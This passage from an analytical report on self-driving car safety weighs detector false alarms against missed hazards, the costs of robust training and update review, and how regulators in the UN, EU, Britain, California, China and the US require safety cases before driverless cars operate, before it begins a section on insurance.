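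Investigators also depend on the companies for data. The NTSB could reconstruct the last six seconds in Tempe because Uber supplied a playback of its sensor readings. By contrast, according to Soha's *Taxi tự lái Cybercab của Tesla đâm va 8 lần* (2026), Tesla cited business confidentiality and blacked out the descriptions of four recent crashes of its Cybercab under human supervision, so readers of those reports cannot reconstruct the sequence of events.

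Hindsight makes it hard to judge whether a particular assurance step would have caught a failure, because the answer is partly a guess about what people would have thought of beforehand. After the Tempe crash, a pedestrian pushing a bicycle outside a crosswalk looks like an obvious entry for a hazard list, but before it, this was one of an enormous number of possible combinations. The guess is most reliable where the weakness was a deliberate choice. Uber's engineers had written the one-second delay, and its managers had decided to rely on a single operator, so a reviewer could have challenged both decisions without foreseeing this pedestrian. The guess is less reliable for Waymo's August release, where the hazard came from two features interacting. A test with a stopped school bus would have revealed the hazard only if the simulated bus behaved in a way that led the software to conclude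 that the car was in the bus's way.

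## What safety and security measures cost in usability

Uber added the one-second braking delay to its Tempe test car because false alarms could make the car brake violently. The company accepted less protection to make the car more usable. A usable self-driving car completes its trips smoothly and at an acceptable speed, without needless stops or constant demands on passengers, remote staff or other road users. Measures that catch more errors or attacks also tend to interrupt more normal driving.

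### Two settings for one detector

Suppose a fleet drives 100,000 miles a day and meets 100 real hazards. At one setting, the fleet's hazard detector misses 1% of them and raises a false alarm every 10,000 miles. At a stricter setting, it misses 0.1% but raises a false alarm every 500 miles.

| Result | First setting | Stricter setting |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards missed per day | 1 | 0.1 |
| False alarms per day | 10 | 200 |
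| Share of alarms that are genuine | 91% | 33% |
| Five-mile rides per false alarm | 2,000 | 100 |

The stricter setting prevents 0.9 misses a day but adds 190 false alarms, or about 211 for every miss prevented. The ratio is this high because the fleet meets a hazard only once every 1,000 miles, while a false alarm can happen anywhere.

Whether the stricter setting is worthwhile depends on how often each kind of error injures someone. If half of all misses do, the stricter setting prevents 0.45 injuries a day from misses. It reduces total injuries if fewer than one in 422 of the extra false alarms causes an injury, for example because the car behind cannot stop in time. That seems likely on an empty street at 20 mph but is much less certain on a crowded freeway, so a developer might reasonably choose different settings for the two roads.

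Besides causing injuries, needless stops inconvenience passengers. A commuter who takes two five-mile rides a day would experience one about every ten weeks of work at the stricter setting, compared with roughly one every four years at the first setting. Passengers may put up with the more frequent stops, but if they go back to driving themselves, the fleet's safety benefit shrinks.

SMIRK, the simulated pedestrian-braking system, had the opposite trade-off. For each false positive its guard against unfamiliar images removed, the system missed pedestrians in nine more individual images. Its developers could defend this because a human driver was there to brake.

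### A longer gap to the car ahead

A cautious assumption in a written rule reduces usability in the same way. Under the safe-distance formula, a car following another at 72 km/h must stay 40.4 metres behind if it can count on braking at 4 m/s². If the developer assumes only 3 m/s², perhaps to allow for a wet road, the third term of the formula rises from 55.1 to 73.5 metres and the required gap grows by 45%, to 58.8 metres.

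If every car in a lane were 4.5 metres long and kept exactly the required gap, the lane would carry about 1,600 cars an hour under the first assumption and 1,140 under the second. A single self-driving car in ordinary traffic leaves a gap of nearly three seconds. Other drivers move into it, and the car has to slow down each time to restore the distance.

Extra checks on the detector's output can also lengthen the required gap. Mohseni and colleagues warn that methods for estimating a network's uncertainty add significant computation and delay. If such a check adds 0.2 seconds to the response time and the braking assumption is unchanged, the required gap grows from 40.4 to 46.7 metres.

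### Braking for nothing

Drivers have complained about needless braking for years. In February 2022, NHTSA opened an inquiry covering about 416,000 Tesla cars after receiving 354 complaints in nine months about cars that braked unexpectedly while driver assistance was on. At the time, the agency knew of no crashes or injuries from the problem.

That is about one complaint for every 1,200 cars, but the complaint rate is a poor measure of how often the cars braked unnecessarily. Most drivers who experience a false alarm never write to a regulator, and those who do may already have had several. Placing these cars on the scale used in the example above would require a count of false alarms and the miles driven.

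Driverless cars have had the problem too. In 2024, NHTSA opened an investigation into Zoox, a robotaxi company owned by Amazon, after its test vehicles braked suddenly and two motorcyclists ran into the back of them. Both riders had minor injuries. Zoox recalled 258 vehicles the following year over unexpected hard braking.

These two crashes show that needless braking can injure people, so false alarms belong in the safety calculation as well as in surveys of passenger comfort. But a cautious fleet won't necessarily have more such crashes. Waymo's cars, even with whatever needless braking they do, had about half as many rear-end injury crashes as human drivers would have had over the same distance.

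### Blocked streets during a power cut

A car can also stop and request help when its confidence is low. Mohseni and colleagues describe a related technique called selective classification, in which a network makes a prediction only when its confidence is high. This makes its predictions more accurate but leaves some cases without one. The car still has to respond in those cases, and it may wait while a person decides.

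On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco affected about 130,000 customers and switched off traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo's cars normally treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes asked remote staff to confirm what they saw before proceeding, a precaution from Waymo's early operations. The company said its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The outage produced a surge of requests, staff fell behind, and cars waiting for an answer blocked traffic. Waymo suspended its service and resumed it the next day.

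The precaution failed abruptly because questions began arriving faster than staff could answer them. Suppose 20 staff members each need 30 seconds to answer a question, so together they can answer 40 a minute. At 30 questions a minute, hardly any car waits long. At 60 a minute, the queue grows by 20 cars every minute and reaches 300 after 15 minutes. The next car to send a question will wait seven and a half minutes in the road.

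This weakness appears only when many cars request help at once, so a test of one car at one dark traffic signal would not have revealed it. The car would have requested help, someone would have answered, and it would have driven on correctly. But the events that lead one car to request help, such as a power cut or an earthquake, often affect a whole city.

A stopped car can also be unsafe, because it can block a fire engine or strand its passengers in a live lane. Developers usually choose stopping as the fallback because a stationary car does little harm by itself, but that reasoning weakens as the number of stopped cars grows.

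Waymo responded by planning an update that would remove some of the checks by giving its cars information about regional outages, so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. This trade-off is sensible if the cars handle dark signals as well as Waymo says, and the company has more evidence on that now than when it introduced the checks. Remote agents also make mistakes, as when the agent in Michigan wrongly told a car that a school bus had no active signals.

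### What robust training costs

Adversarial training can make a network harder to attack. At each step, an algorithm searches for the small change to an image that most increases the network's error, and the network then learns from the altered image. A small theoretical example shows why this can also make the network less accurate on ordinary images.

Suppose a network has to decide whether an object is a pedestrian. One strong clue, such as the overall shape, is right 95% of the time, and no small change to the image affects it. There are also 100 faint clues in the texture. Each is barely better than a guess, but a network that combines them is right 99% of the time. An attacker who shifts every faint clue slightly in the wrong direction can reverse the combined result, leaving the network right only 1% of the time. Training against this attack teaches the network to ignore the texture.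 Its accuracy is then 95% with or without an attacker, which is four percentage points lower than before when there is no attack.

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) built a mathematical example of this kind in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* and proved that no classifier in that setting can have both very high ordinary accuracy and high accuracy under attack. The proof depends on which clues are available, so a new sensor that supplied a second strong clue would change the result.

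Experiments on real images have found a trade-off too. The table gives results on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny photographs of animals and vehicles. The attacker may change each colour value by up to eight steps out of 255. The first two rows come from *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2018), by Madry, Makelov and colleagues. The last comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), by Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues.

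| Training | Accuracy on ordinary images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 2018 | 95.2% | 3.5% |
| Adversarial, 2018 | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| Adversarial, with a larger network and many synthetic images, 2024 | 93.7% | 73.7% |

In 2018, adversarial training raised the error rate on ordinary images from 4.8% to 12.7%. By 2024, newer methods had recovered most of the lost accuracy while resisting a stronger set of attacks, but they need far more computing power to train. They are also still less accurate than ordinary networks, which have improved too. The best ordinary networks now classify more than 99% of these images correctly.

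These networks classify tiny photographs, so their percentages can't be applied to a detector that has to find people in a street. The protection is also narrow, covering small pixel changes but not stickers on a stop sign.

When attacks are rare, robust training is worthwhile only if it adds very few ordinary misses, as the fleet in the first example shows. Suppose the training raised the share of ordinary hazards that the detector misses from 1% to 2%, adding one miss a day. If attackers interfered with one hazard in 100,000, the fleet would meet an attack about once every 1,000 days, so even perfect protection would prevent only one miss in that time. The training would reduce total misses only if attackers interfered with more than about one hazard in a hundred. Because a published attack could suddenly make attacks more common, a developer might prepare a more robust network in advance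 and keep it in reserve.

### Waiting for approval of an update

Updates give an attacker a way into every car in a fleet and can introduce new errors. Under UN Regulation No. 156, the companion to the UN's security regulation, manufacturers must protect updates against tampering and work out whether each one affects a property that an authority has approved. If it does, the manufacturer must involve the authority before the update reaches customers.

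The wait differs greatly between countries. Electrek (2026) reports that Tesla can release updates to its supervised driving system in the United States without prior approval, while European rules require approval before anyone can use such a system on public roads. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, examined the system for more than a year and a half, on a test track and on public roads, before approving it in April 2026. The system is driver assistance, not an ADS, but the question of whether updates need prior approval would also apply to a driverless car.

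Regulators can approve later changes faster. On 3 November, the RDW approved a lower limit on how far the system may exceed the speed limit, along with a new name, "Tesla Assisted Driving". It classed these as minor changes, so the original approval remained valid, according to Tesla Mag's *De +50 % à +10 %* (2026). The RDW still checked how Tesla had implemented the changes and how the car behaved afterwards. Germany's transport minister had announced the agreement with Tesla on the lower limit four weeks earlier, but the RDW's review may have taken more or less time than that.

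A speed cap is easy to class as a minor change because an inspector can read the number and test it. Retraining a detector to improve it in fog may also change how it behaves in clear daylight, which makes the change harder to class.

Delaying an update to check it can reduce safety as well as convenience. Suppose an update removes a fault that causes two incidents a week, but has a 5% chance of introducing a new fault that would cause ten incidents a week for eight weeks before engineers withdrew the update. A check that catches three-quarters of new faults prevents three incidents on average (0.05 × 0.75 × 80). The check is worthwhile if it takes one week, because the old fault causes only two incidents in that time. If it takes four weeks, the old fault causes eight, and the fleet would have been safer without the check.

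Delaying an update that only adds a comfort feature harms nobody, which is a reason to sort updates by what they change and how urgent they are. Operators can also gain time for the check by narrowing the ODD, as Waymo did when it took its cars off freeways, though this reduces service. Narrowing the ODD may not work for urgent security repairs, because an attacker who has found a way into the software can use it on any road.

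### Can better technology avoid the trade-off?

Engineers who doubt that safety must reduce usability can use the same fleet as an example. Suppose its developer keeps the first setting and adds a second, different sensor that misses only one in ten of the hazards the first misses. The car brakes if either sensor reports a hazard. The fleet now misses 0.1 hazards a day, the same as with the stricter setting. If the second sensor also raises a false alarm every 10,000 miles, the fleet has about 20 false alarms a day instead of 200.

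Better training data, a better network, or a milder response can have the same effect. For example, a car can ease off the accelerator at the first doubtful signal and brake hard only if later images confirm it. This makes false alarms less unpleasant without ignoring the hazard. Over several years, a company can make its cars both safer and smoother, so comparing an old car with a new one may reveal no trade-off.

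But someone still has to choose a threshold for the improved car. With two sensors, the developer could make both more sensitive to reduce misses further, or less sensitive to remove most of the remaining false alarms. The trade-off disappears only if the detector separates hazards from harmless objects perfectly, and no detector tested on real streets comes close. New sensors also cost money, which matters to a company that wants to sell cheap cars.

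A given detector can reduce misses only by raising more false alarms, but a better detector can reduce both. Developers who cite the trade-off to excuse frequent misses may therefore need a better detector. Critics who demand fewer misses from a company's existing detector are also demanding more false alarms. Cooper (2024) notes in *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* that reliability and the ability to work at large scale typically conflict in computing. Because law and policy contain similar conflicts, Cooper suggests using trade-offs to explain machine learning to policymakers. For that to work, developers have to disclose which setting they chose and how many misses and false alarms the alternatives would have produced.

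### A speed setting that Swedish officials rejected

Sometimes the law has already settled the trade-off between safety and usability, as it has with speed limits. Tesla's supervised system has a setting called Speed Offset, which lets the driver choose how far the car may exceed the limit. The version the Dutch authority first approved allowed a margin of up to 50%, so the car could travel at 45 km/h in a 30 km/h zone, by the calculation in UA.News' *Tesla limits speeding for driver-assistance system in Europe*. However, Just Auto reports from the Finnish regulator's assessment that the system could not exceed the legal maximum of 120 km/h on Finnish motorways.

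The setting is useful because a car that keeps strictly to the limit while everyone else drives faster holds up traffic and encourages risky overtaking. The RDW described the margin as a deviation to be used when safety and traffic flow require it.

The Swedish Transport Administration, which runs the country's roads, objected in a letter to the committee of EU member states that votes on such systems. It argued that automated systems that routinely break speed limits could weaken the law and the safety gains people expect from automation, according to Claims Journal (2026). It recommended a vote against the system unless Tesla removed the setting. Sweden's separate approval authority also raised concerns with Tesla and the RDW, including at a two-hour meeting in June, according to GoAuto (2026).

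The letter combines two objections, and the one about safety can be checked by calculation. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so a car going 50% over the limit needs 2.25 times the braking distance it would need at the limit, and a car going 10% over needs 1.21 times. Tesla could in principle respond with evidence that matching the speed of traffic prevents enough other crashes to make up for the longer braking distance.

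Such evidence would not answer the legal objection. A speed limit is a decision by public authorities about how to balance travel time against danger, and it binds even drivers who are sure they could safely go faster. A manufacturer that builds in a margin above the limit partly replaces that decision with its own. Tesla's manual tells drivers not to rely on the system alone for speed limits and to drive at a safe speed, which leaves the responsibility with them. Drivers can speed in any car, but most cars have no feature that does it automatically.

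The version of Tesla's FSD that the RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, approved in November limits the margin above the speed limit to 10% and resets it to zero each time the car starts. On a French motorway with a limit of 130 km/h, the highest possible setting falls from 195 to 143 km/h. The RDW has also approved a requirement that drivers keep their hands on the wheel above 130 km/h (San Vicente, 2026, *Fini les excès de vitesse, Tesla met à jour son FSD*). Both changes make the system less convenient, and the second also gives the driver more to do.

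By the time of the November change, nine other EU countries had recognised the Dutch approval, and Traficom, the Finnish regulator, added Finland on 10 November. According to the European Transport Safety Council's *Q&A* (2026), the remaining countries were waiting for the committee, which might vote on 15 December. Approval needs at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing 65% of the EU's population, as UNN's *Tesla still without FSD Autopilot in the EU* (2026) explains.

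The lower margin largely resolves the safety objection but only partly resolves the legal one, because a car that may exceed the limit by 10% can still break the law. The same setting would be harder to defend in a driverless taxi. Nobody in the car would have chosen to speed or could answer for it, so full responsibility would fall on the company that wrote the software and the authority that allowed the setting.

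## What regulators require before driverless cars may operate

The Dutch vehicle authority could check Tesla's speed margin by reading a percentage and testing it on the road. It is harder to check whether a driverless car detects pedestrians well enough. The regulator has to decide before anyone gets hurt, with few miles of driving to judge by. The developer wants approval and knows far more than the regulator about the training data and the failures found in testing. A brake standard can specify a stopping distance, but no generally accepted standard sets a limit on how many people a learned detector may miss.

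A driving test for humans takes less than an hour, and it works because examiners already know a lot about people. A learner who stops for a pedestrian in a blue coat will also stop for one in a high-visibility jacket. An examiner can't assume this of a neural network. SMIRK, the simulated braking system, missed a construction worker far more often than it missed a child or a businesswoman.

Many regulators now require the developer to argue that the car is safe, and then they check the argument. The United Nations has adopted the most widely supported version of this approach.

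### Six requirements in the UN rules

On 24 June 2026, the UN forum where governments agree on technical rules for vehicles voted for two closely matched texts, UN Regulation No. 185 and a Global Technical Regulation (GTR). Both cover systems that perform the whole driving task within a stated operational design domain (ODD), including Level 3 systems, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Japan's co-chair of the drafting group explained to the forum in March that the texts rely more on the manufacturer's management, its safety case and on-road monitoring than on fixed pass-or-fail tests, according to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026).

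The company must first run a safety management system that covers the ADS from development until after sale. According to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's account of the January draft of the GTR, independent auditors from inside and outside the company must examine this system periodically. Uber's self-driving division had no working system of this kind when its test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe. An auditor with no knowledge of neural networks could have asked who reviewed the recordings of the division's operators.

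The manufacturer must then show that its test environments (simulation, tracks and public roads) are credible, and the authority judges whether each is suitable for the claim it supports. The January draft also covered the qualifications of the people who run the simulation tools, a provision that the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), a US trade body for carmakers, called extremely prescriptive. Qualified staff can still build a misleading simulator, so the authority also needs real runs to compare with the simulated ones, as in the model-car experiment.

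The manufacturer must next make a safety case, which defines the ODD, including its roads, speeds, weather and lighting, and argues from evidence that the ADS is free from unreasonable risk there. The draft also requires that the ADS not cause collisions, that it respond to relevant objects, and that it try to reduce the severity of any crash it can't avoid. After a collision, the car must stay where it is unless a road safety agent directs it to move. The alliance objects that such agents can take a long time to arrive in parts of the United States. But a rule like this would have forbidden the manoeuvre in which a Cruise car dragged a woman 20 feet.

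The authority reviews the safety case and may order confirmatory tests. These tests can expose a false claim about ordinary driving but are very unlikely to find a rare failure. Suppose a detector misses one pedestrian conflict in a thousand, a thousand times the one-in-a-million limit used earlier. It would still have about a 90% chance of passing all of 100 independent track tests (0.999^100).

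After approval, the manufacturer has to monitor its cars and report the most serious events to the authority quickly and wider trends periodically. In the draft, an injury counts if it needs "medical attention". The alliance objects that this could include somebody who buys a bandage at a pharmacy. A low threshold creates paperwork, but minor injuries are much more common than serious ones, so they can reveal a bad software release sooner. The authority can use them this way only if it also knows how far the cars drove.

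Every car needs a recorder for safety-related data. The manufacturer must protect the data from tampering, make it retrievable in standard formats and explain how to read it. Investigators would then depend less on the manufacturer's cooperation, though they may still need the original sensor data to identify a pedestrian the software missed.

### A careful driver, but no number

The central requirement is that an ADS perform "at least to the level of a competent and careful human driver", but according to Sidley, the GTR contains no objective, quantitative performance requirements.

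Under the proposed guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, manufacturers would choose their own method and explain how they define such a driver. The guidance would not rank any approach above another in advance. Some approaches compare the automated driving system (ADS) with a reference driver, while others look at the system's behaviour.

The choice of assessment method can change the result. Waymo compared its car in the Santa Monica school crash with an attentive driver, apparently one travelling at the same speed, and the car did better in that comparison. An assessor who judged the car's behaviour instead might fault its speed.

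The alliance warns that the draft does not define "sufficient" validation, so testing could go on indefinitely. The same gap could let a company stop testing too early. Two competent authorities could also reach different decisions on the same safety case.

The UN rules don't prescribe any particular technology, so a learned detector has to meet the same general requirements as hand-written software, and its training data matter only as part of the manufacturer's evidence. UN experts have dealt with machine learning mainly in separate documents. One lists risks over a system's life, such as poor documentation and gradual drift in a company's processes, and illustrates ways to manage them, according to GlobalAutoRegs. A 2023 draft resolution, also on GlobalAutoRegs, recommended that developers validate AI systems before deployment and that software updates not significantly modify a certified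 function without further certification. But finding out whether retraining had significantly changed a detector would itself require thorough testing.

### From a vote in Geneva to a rule on the road

Regulation No. 185, which was put to a vote in June, will become binding on 30 January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the treaty's parties object. That date is six months after a United Nations (2026) treaty notice of 30 July, which still calls the regulation a draft. The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) gives the number of parties as 62, so blocking it would take 13 objections. That is unlikely, because more than half of the parties voted, all in favour. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* gave an expected entry into force within about a month, but the treaty notice rules that out. As of December 2026, no manufacturer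 can hold an approval under the regulation.

The guidance will come later still, and the forum may adopt it in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). Authorities could therefore receive applications for at least a few weeks without agreed guidance on what a careful driver is. The drafting group also expects at least two rounds of amendments to both texts, with final proposals due by January 2029, according to its request for a new mandate, posted on GlobalAutoRegs.

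Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 agreement whose member countries recognise one another's approvals. The GTR falls under a 1998 agreement that includes the United States, Canada and China and doesn't provide for mutual recognition. The GTR has no single start date because each country decides how much of it to put into national law. A country that can't adopt it must tell the forum why in writing, as NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains. The United States voted for the GTR, but Sidley thinks the country almost certainly won't copy the text into its own regulations.

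### Approval before sale in the EU and Britain

Manufacturers in the European Union don't have to wait for Regulation No. 185, because the EU has had its own type-approval rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022. The EU explains in those rules that tests alone are not enough because these systems are so complex. To obtain type approval, manufacturers must also supply documents demonstrating that the system poses no unreasonable safety risk to its occupants or other road users. Member states still regulate where and how these vehicles operate in traffic.

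A footnote in the EU text of 2022 suggests an indicative limit of one death per 10 million hours of operation, though manufacturers may justify another measure. At RAND's figure of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, American drivers averaging 25 mph would have about one death per 3.7 million hours, so the EU limit is about 2.7 times as demanding. By the zero-failure bound, showing that a fleet meets the limit would take 30 million hours without a death, or 750 million miles at that speed. Waymo has driven a little over a third of that distance. The limit can guide a manufacturer's analysis, but no manufacturer could do enough road testing before approval to show that its fleet meets it.

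Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 allows the government to authorise a vehicle only if it can drive itself safely and legally. The government must publish safety principles for judging this. The principles should aim to ensure that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers, and that they make British roads safer. A draft of the principles appeared in June 2026.

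The phrase resembles one in British criminal law, which defines careless driving as driving below the standard expected of a competent and careful driver. Court practice won't help the authorising officials much, because a court judges a single piece of driving after it has happened, while the officials have to apply a similar test to millions of manoeuvres that haven't happened yet.

A company can also commit a criminal offence under the Act by giving false safety information or withholding safety information. In 2025 the government said it aimed to allow small pilots of driverless passenger services from spring 2026 and to put the whole Act into effect in the second half of 2027. As of December 2026, the full authorisation scheme is not yet in effect.

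### Permits in California and China

In California, a company needs a permit from the Department of Motor Vehicles to test or deploy cars without a driver. To charge passengers, it also needs permission from the state's utilities regulator. Rules from April 2026 require applicants to the department to submit a safety case. Earlier rules required less, including a description of the ODD, a summary of testing and the company's certification that it considered the vehicles safe. Waymo, which runs one of the largest driverless services in the world, obtained its first driverless permits under those earlier rules and so did not have to submit a safety case.

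A permit can also be easier to withdraw than a type approval that many countries have recognised. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits 22 days after the dragging accident, before any court or federal agency had established a defect.

In China, companies have needed permits from local authorities to run driverless taxis in designated areas. The national government announced rules in August 2026. In January, China's representative had told a UN working party that its corresponding regulation was based on the draft GTR but had additional and more detailed provisions, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). Chinese rules may therefore share the UN's emphasis on management and safety cases while leaving manufacturers less freedom in how they provide evidence. Complying with the GTR wouldn't be enough to satisfy the Chinese rules, because the 1998 agreement doesn't provide for mutual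 recognition.

### Why a steering wheel matters in the United States

American manufacturers certify their own vehicles to federal standards. These standards cover things like brakes, lights and tyres, but none yet covers how an automated driving system (ADS) drives. A Waymo car with a steering wheel and pedals therefore needs no federal approval of its driving software.

Zoox's robotaxi has no steering wheel or pedals and doesn't comply with every standard, so the company had to ask NHTSA for an exemption. In July 2026, NHTSA allowed it to deploy up to 2,500 vehicles a year commercially for two years, according to *Green Lights and Red Flags* (Fischer, 2026). Under the procedure in NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026), the agency must invite public comments and find that the exemption is in the public interest and that one of four legal grounds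 applies. One ground is that the vehicle is at least as safe overall as vehicles that meet every standard. NHTSA can also set operating conditions and change them as the technology develops.

Federal officials examined Zoox closely before its commercial launch because its vehicles lack manual controls. Equally complex software in a conventional car would not have needed their approval. NHTSA is now rewriting standards that assume a human driver, such as those for windscreen wipers and gear displays. Once it finishes, vehicles like Zoox's may no longer need exemptions, and this review before deployment could disappear unless a standard for driving performance replaces it.

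NHTSA relies mostly on what happens after deployment. Between mid-June and the end of 2025, it received reports of 517 alleged crashes involving an automated driving system. Its contacts with companies under the crash-reporting order, which also covers driver assistance, contributed to seven investigations and prompted seven recalls by July 2026. That month, the agency wrote to developers about driverless cars that had driven into emergency scenes or blocked ambulances. According to Fischer, the agency called this a "functional insufficiency" in the letter but set no performance standard and named no company.

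The agency began work on performance requirements for ADS in March 2026. American law requires federal safety standards to be objective, so that a manufacturer can determine whether its vehicle complies. This sensibly protects against arbitrary officials, but it makes a standard for learned components very hard to write, because there is still no agreed objective measure of whether perception is safe enough. In a report to Congress the same month, NHTSA (2026) described its work on artificial intelligence and ways to validate it as "introductory research". The alliance suggests that duties to document and report could go into other kinds of federal regulation, which don't have to work like a test standard.

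NHTSA also proposed a voluntary programme, AV STEP, in January 2025. It would have given participating companies a route to federal review that included independent assessments of their safety processes. The agency has since withdrawn the proposal, according to Crowell & Moring's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

State laws fill some of the gap, but unevenly. A 2025 Texas law requires companies to obtain authorisation for commercial driverless service. Companies obtain it largely by stating that their vehicles meet certain conditions, such as being able to obey traffic law and stop safely if the ADS fails. Texas therefore requires approval, but on much less evidence than California does.

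### Three answers to "how safe is safe enough?"

Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND argued in *The Enemy of Good* (2017) that waiting for nearly perfect self-driving cars would lead to more deaths. They compared allowing the cars once they were 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. The earlier release saved more lives in nearly all the futures they modelled, and in many of them it eventually saved over half a million more.

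Suppose 40,000 people would die in crashes each year if humans did all the driving, and cars that are 10% safer take over a quarter of it. Those cars would prevent 1,000 deaths a year, so delaying them by five years would lead to 5,000 more deaths.

But a regulator can't readily tell that a new car is 10% safer. The calculation that gave 5 billion miles for a 20% improvement gives about 22 billion miles for a 10% improvement in the death rate, and even then the fleet would pass the test only half the time. If the cars are 10% more dangerous instead, the same rollout would add 1,000 deaths a year rather than prevent 1,000. RAND's argument is strong against a regulator who insists on near-perfection, but it is a much weaker reason to approve a particular car whose safety is unknown. Starting with a small deployment and expanding it as evidence arrives limits the harm from either approving a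 dangerous car or delaying a safe one. Permits with changeable conditions allow roughly this approach.

Philip Koopman, the safety engineer who analysed the Cruise crash, and the legal scholar William Widen object to relying on averages, even accurate ones. They argue in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* that a fall in total harm can hide risk shifted onto vulnerable people, and that it doesn't excuse negligent driving. In a hypothetical city, 60 car occupants and 40 pedestrians die each year. Self-driving cars reduce occupant deaths to 20 but raise pedestrian deaths to 50. Total deaths fall by 30%, but pedestrians, who never chose to ride in the cars, are worse off.

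A rule that no group may become worse off would block this deployment. It would also require more evidence, because each group has fewer crashes than the whole population. The insurance institute's study of Waymo, for example, had too few crashes with cyclists to show whether Waymo's cars were better or worse than human drivers at avoiding them. Testing many groups also creates false alarms. If a fleet were exactly as safe as human drivers for 20 separate groups, testing each group with a 5% error rate would wrongly find at least one group worse off 64% of the time. Regulators who adopt this rule should name the groups in advance, starting with people outside the car, and accept that early results will often be inconclusive.

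Freedom from unreasonable risk is the most flexible of the three tests because it lets regulators consider averages, vulnerable groups and single patterns of behaviour. Waymo's injury crash rate easily meets a test based on averages, but a regulator could still reasonably refuse to tolerate cars that drive past stopped school buses.

Because of this flexibility, somebody has to decide what is reasonable. Koopman would base that decision on established engineering practice. He told members of Congress in *Written Testimony of Dr. Philip Koopman* (2023) that conforming to the industry's own standards was the only viable way to get safety. Conformance gives an assessor something definite to check, although the standards don't state an acceptable miss rate either.

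In a survey of 2,130 American adults in December 2024, 68% wanted stricter safety standards for driverless cars than for ordinary ones, and 3% wanted looser ones, according to the consumer organisation Consumer Reports (2026). The survey also found that 79% supported a "vision test" to show that driverless cars detect people and objects as well as a human driver would. Respondents probably assumed that experts would know what score a car should need to pass.

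### Who can judge a safety case?

The safety case for a robotaxi in a city needs far more evidence than the 34 items in SMIRK's. Its reviewers have to understand machine learning, simulation, statistics and vehicle engineering, and the companies that build such cars want to hire people with the same skills. The Dutch authority spent more than a year and a half assessing Tesla's supervised system, even though that system has a human driver to catch mistakes.

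Reviewers also need access to detailed results. A commercial developer could truthfully report an overall miss rate and leave out the breakdown by type of pedestrian, which revealed SMIRK's problem with the construction worker. An assessor should therefore be able to ask for the individual failures and choose some of the test cases. The alliance worries that the UN rules could expose trade secrets, which is a reason to keep some documents confidential but not to withhold them from the authority.

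Consumer Reports warned NHTSA that without independent assessment, safety cases could become "unreviewed self-attestations". The alliance replies, in effect, that outside reviewers rely on subjective judgement and may lack the technical capacity to assess an automated driving system in complex traffic. That may well be true of some reviewers, but a developer's own staff also make subjective judgements, and they have more to lose from an unfavourable assessment.

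Assessors also face a conflict of interest if the developer chooses and pays them, because those known to be strict may get less work. Cruise paid for the investigations that explained its own crash. In aviation, the US regulator let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, and two of these aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. A congressional inquiry later criticised the conflicts of interest in that arrangement. A regulator could reduce the conflict by choosing the assessor itself and billing the developer.

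Mutual recognition makes each authority's judgement more important, because one approval can give a manufacturer access to many markets. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Switzerland asked whether the draft regulation's competence requirements for approval authorities also applied to countries that accept an approval granted elsewhere. Britain's representative answered that they applied only to the authority that grants it. A small country therefore doesn't need its own team of specialists. But a manufacturer could apply to the authority it expects to be most lenient, and other countries would have to rely on that authority's work.

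### Where the precondition claim holds

We can test whether regulators depend on assurance by asking what evidence each one demands, who checks it, and whether a car could operate without it. This section describes the requirements as of December 2026.

| Jurisdiction | Evidence required before service | Who checks it | Could a car run commercially without it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Tests, and documents showing no unreasonable risk | A type-approval authority | Not under EU type approval |
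| Britain | Evidence that the car drives safely and legally, judged against safety principles | The government | Not under the full scheme, which isn't yet in operation |
| California | A safety case, since April 2026 | The Department of Motor Vehicles | Not under a new permit, though Waymo began under weaker rules |
| China | Whatever the permit requires, with national rules announced in August 2026 | Local and national authorities | No, because a permit is necessary |
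| Texas | Mainly the company's own statements | The state receives them | Yes, without an independently reviewed safety case |
| US federal government | Certification to standards that don't cover automated driving | Nobody in advance, unless the car needs an exemption | Yes, if the car meets the existing standards |

The EU and California legally require safety assurance before driverless cars may operate, and Britain will once its full scheme is in operation. US federal law does not require it for cars with conventional controls. China requires permission, but how much assurance that involves depends on the evidence behind each permit.

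Where the law requires a safety case, the argument must satisfy an official, but it need not use a method that engineers generally accept as sufficient. Authorities can require a safety case today because they haven't specified how strong its evidence must be. They can therefore approve a car before the technical questions are answered, but a car approved in one country might have been refused in another.

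Waymo built a safety case before California required one, and it publishes crash data that no federal rule requires it to analyse. It had practical reasons, since cities, business partners and worried passengers can turn a company away without a law requiring them to. It is doubtful that those reasons would persuade a less cautious company to produce similar evidence, and the law in a state like Texas does little to compel it.

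## What insurers need in order to cover driverless cars

A driverless taxi company can operate in Texas without an independently reviewed safety case, but somebody still has to pay when one of its cars injures a person. Usually an insurer takes on that duty in return for a premium. The insurer has to estimate what the car's crashes will cost, rather than decide, as a regulator does, whether the car is safe enough. It can cover a fairly dangerous car if the premium is high enough.

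### Pricing a car without a driver

Insurers calculate the basic price of motor cover by multiplying how often claims occur by their average cost. If drivers have one injury claim per million miles and each costs $50,000 (illustrative figures), injury claims cost 5 cents a mile. The insurer then adds its expenses and a margin.

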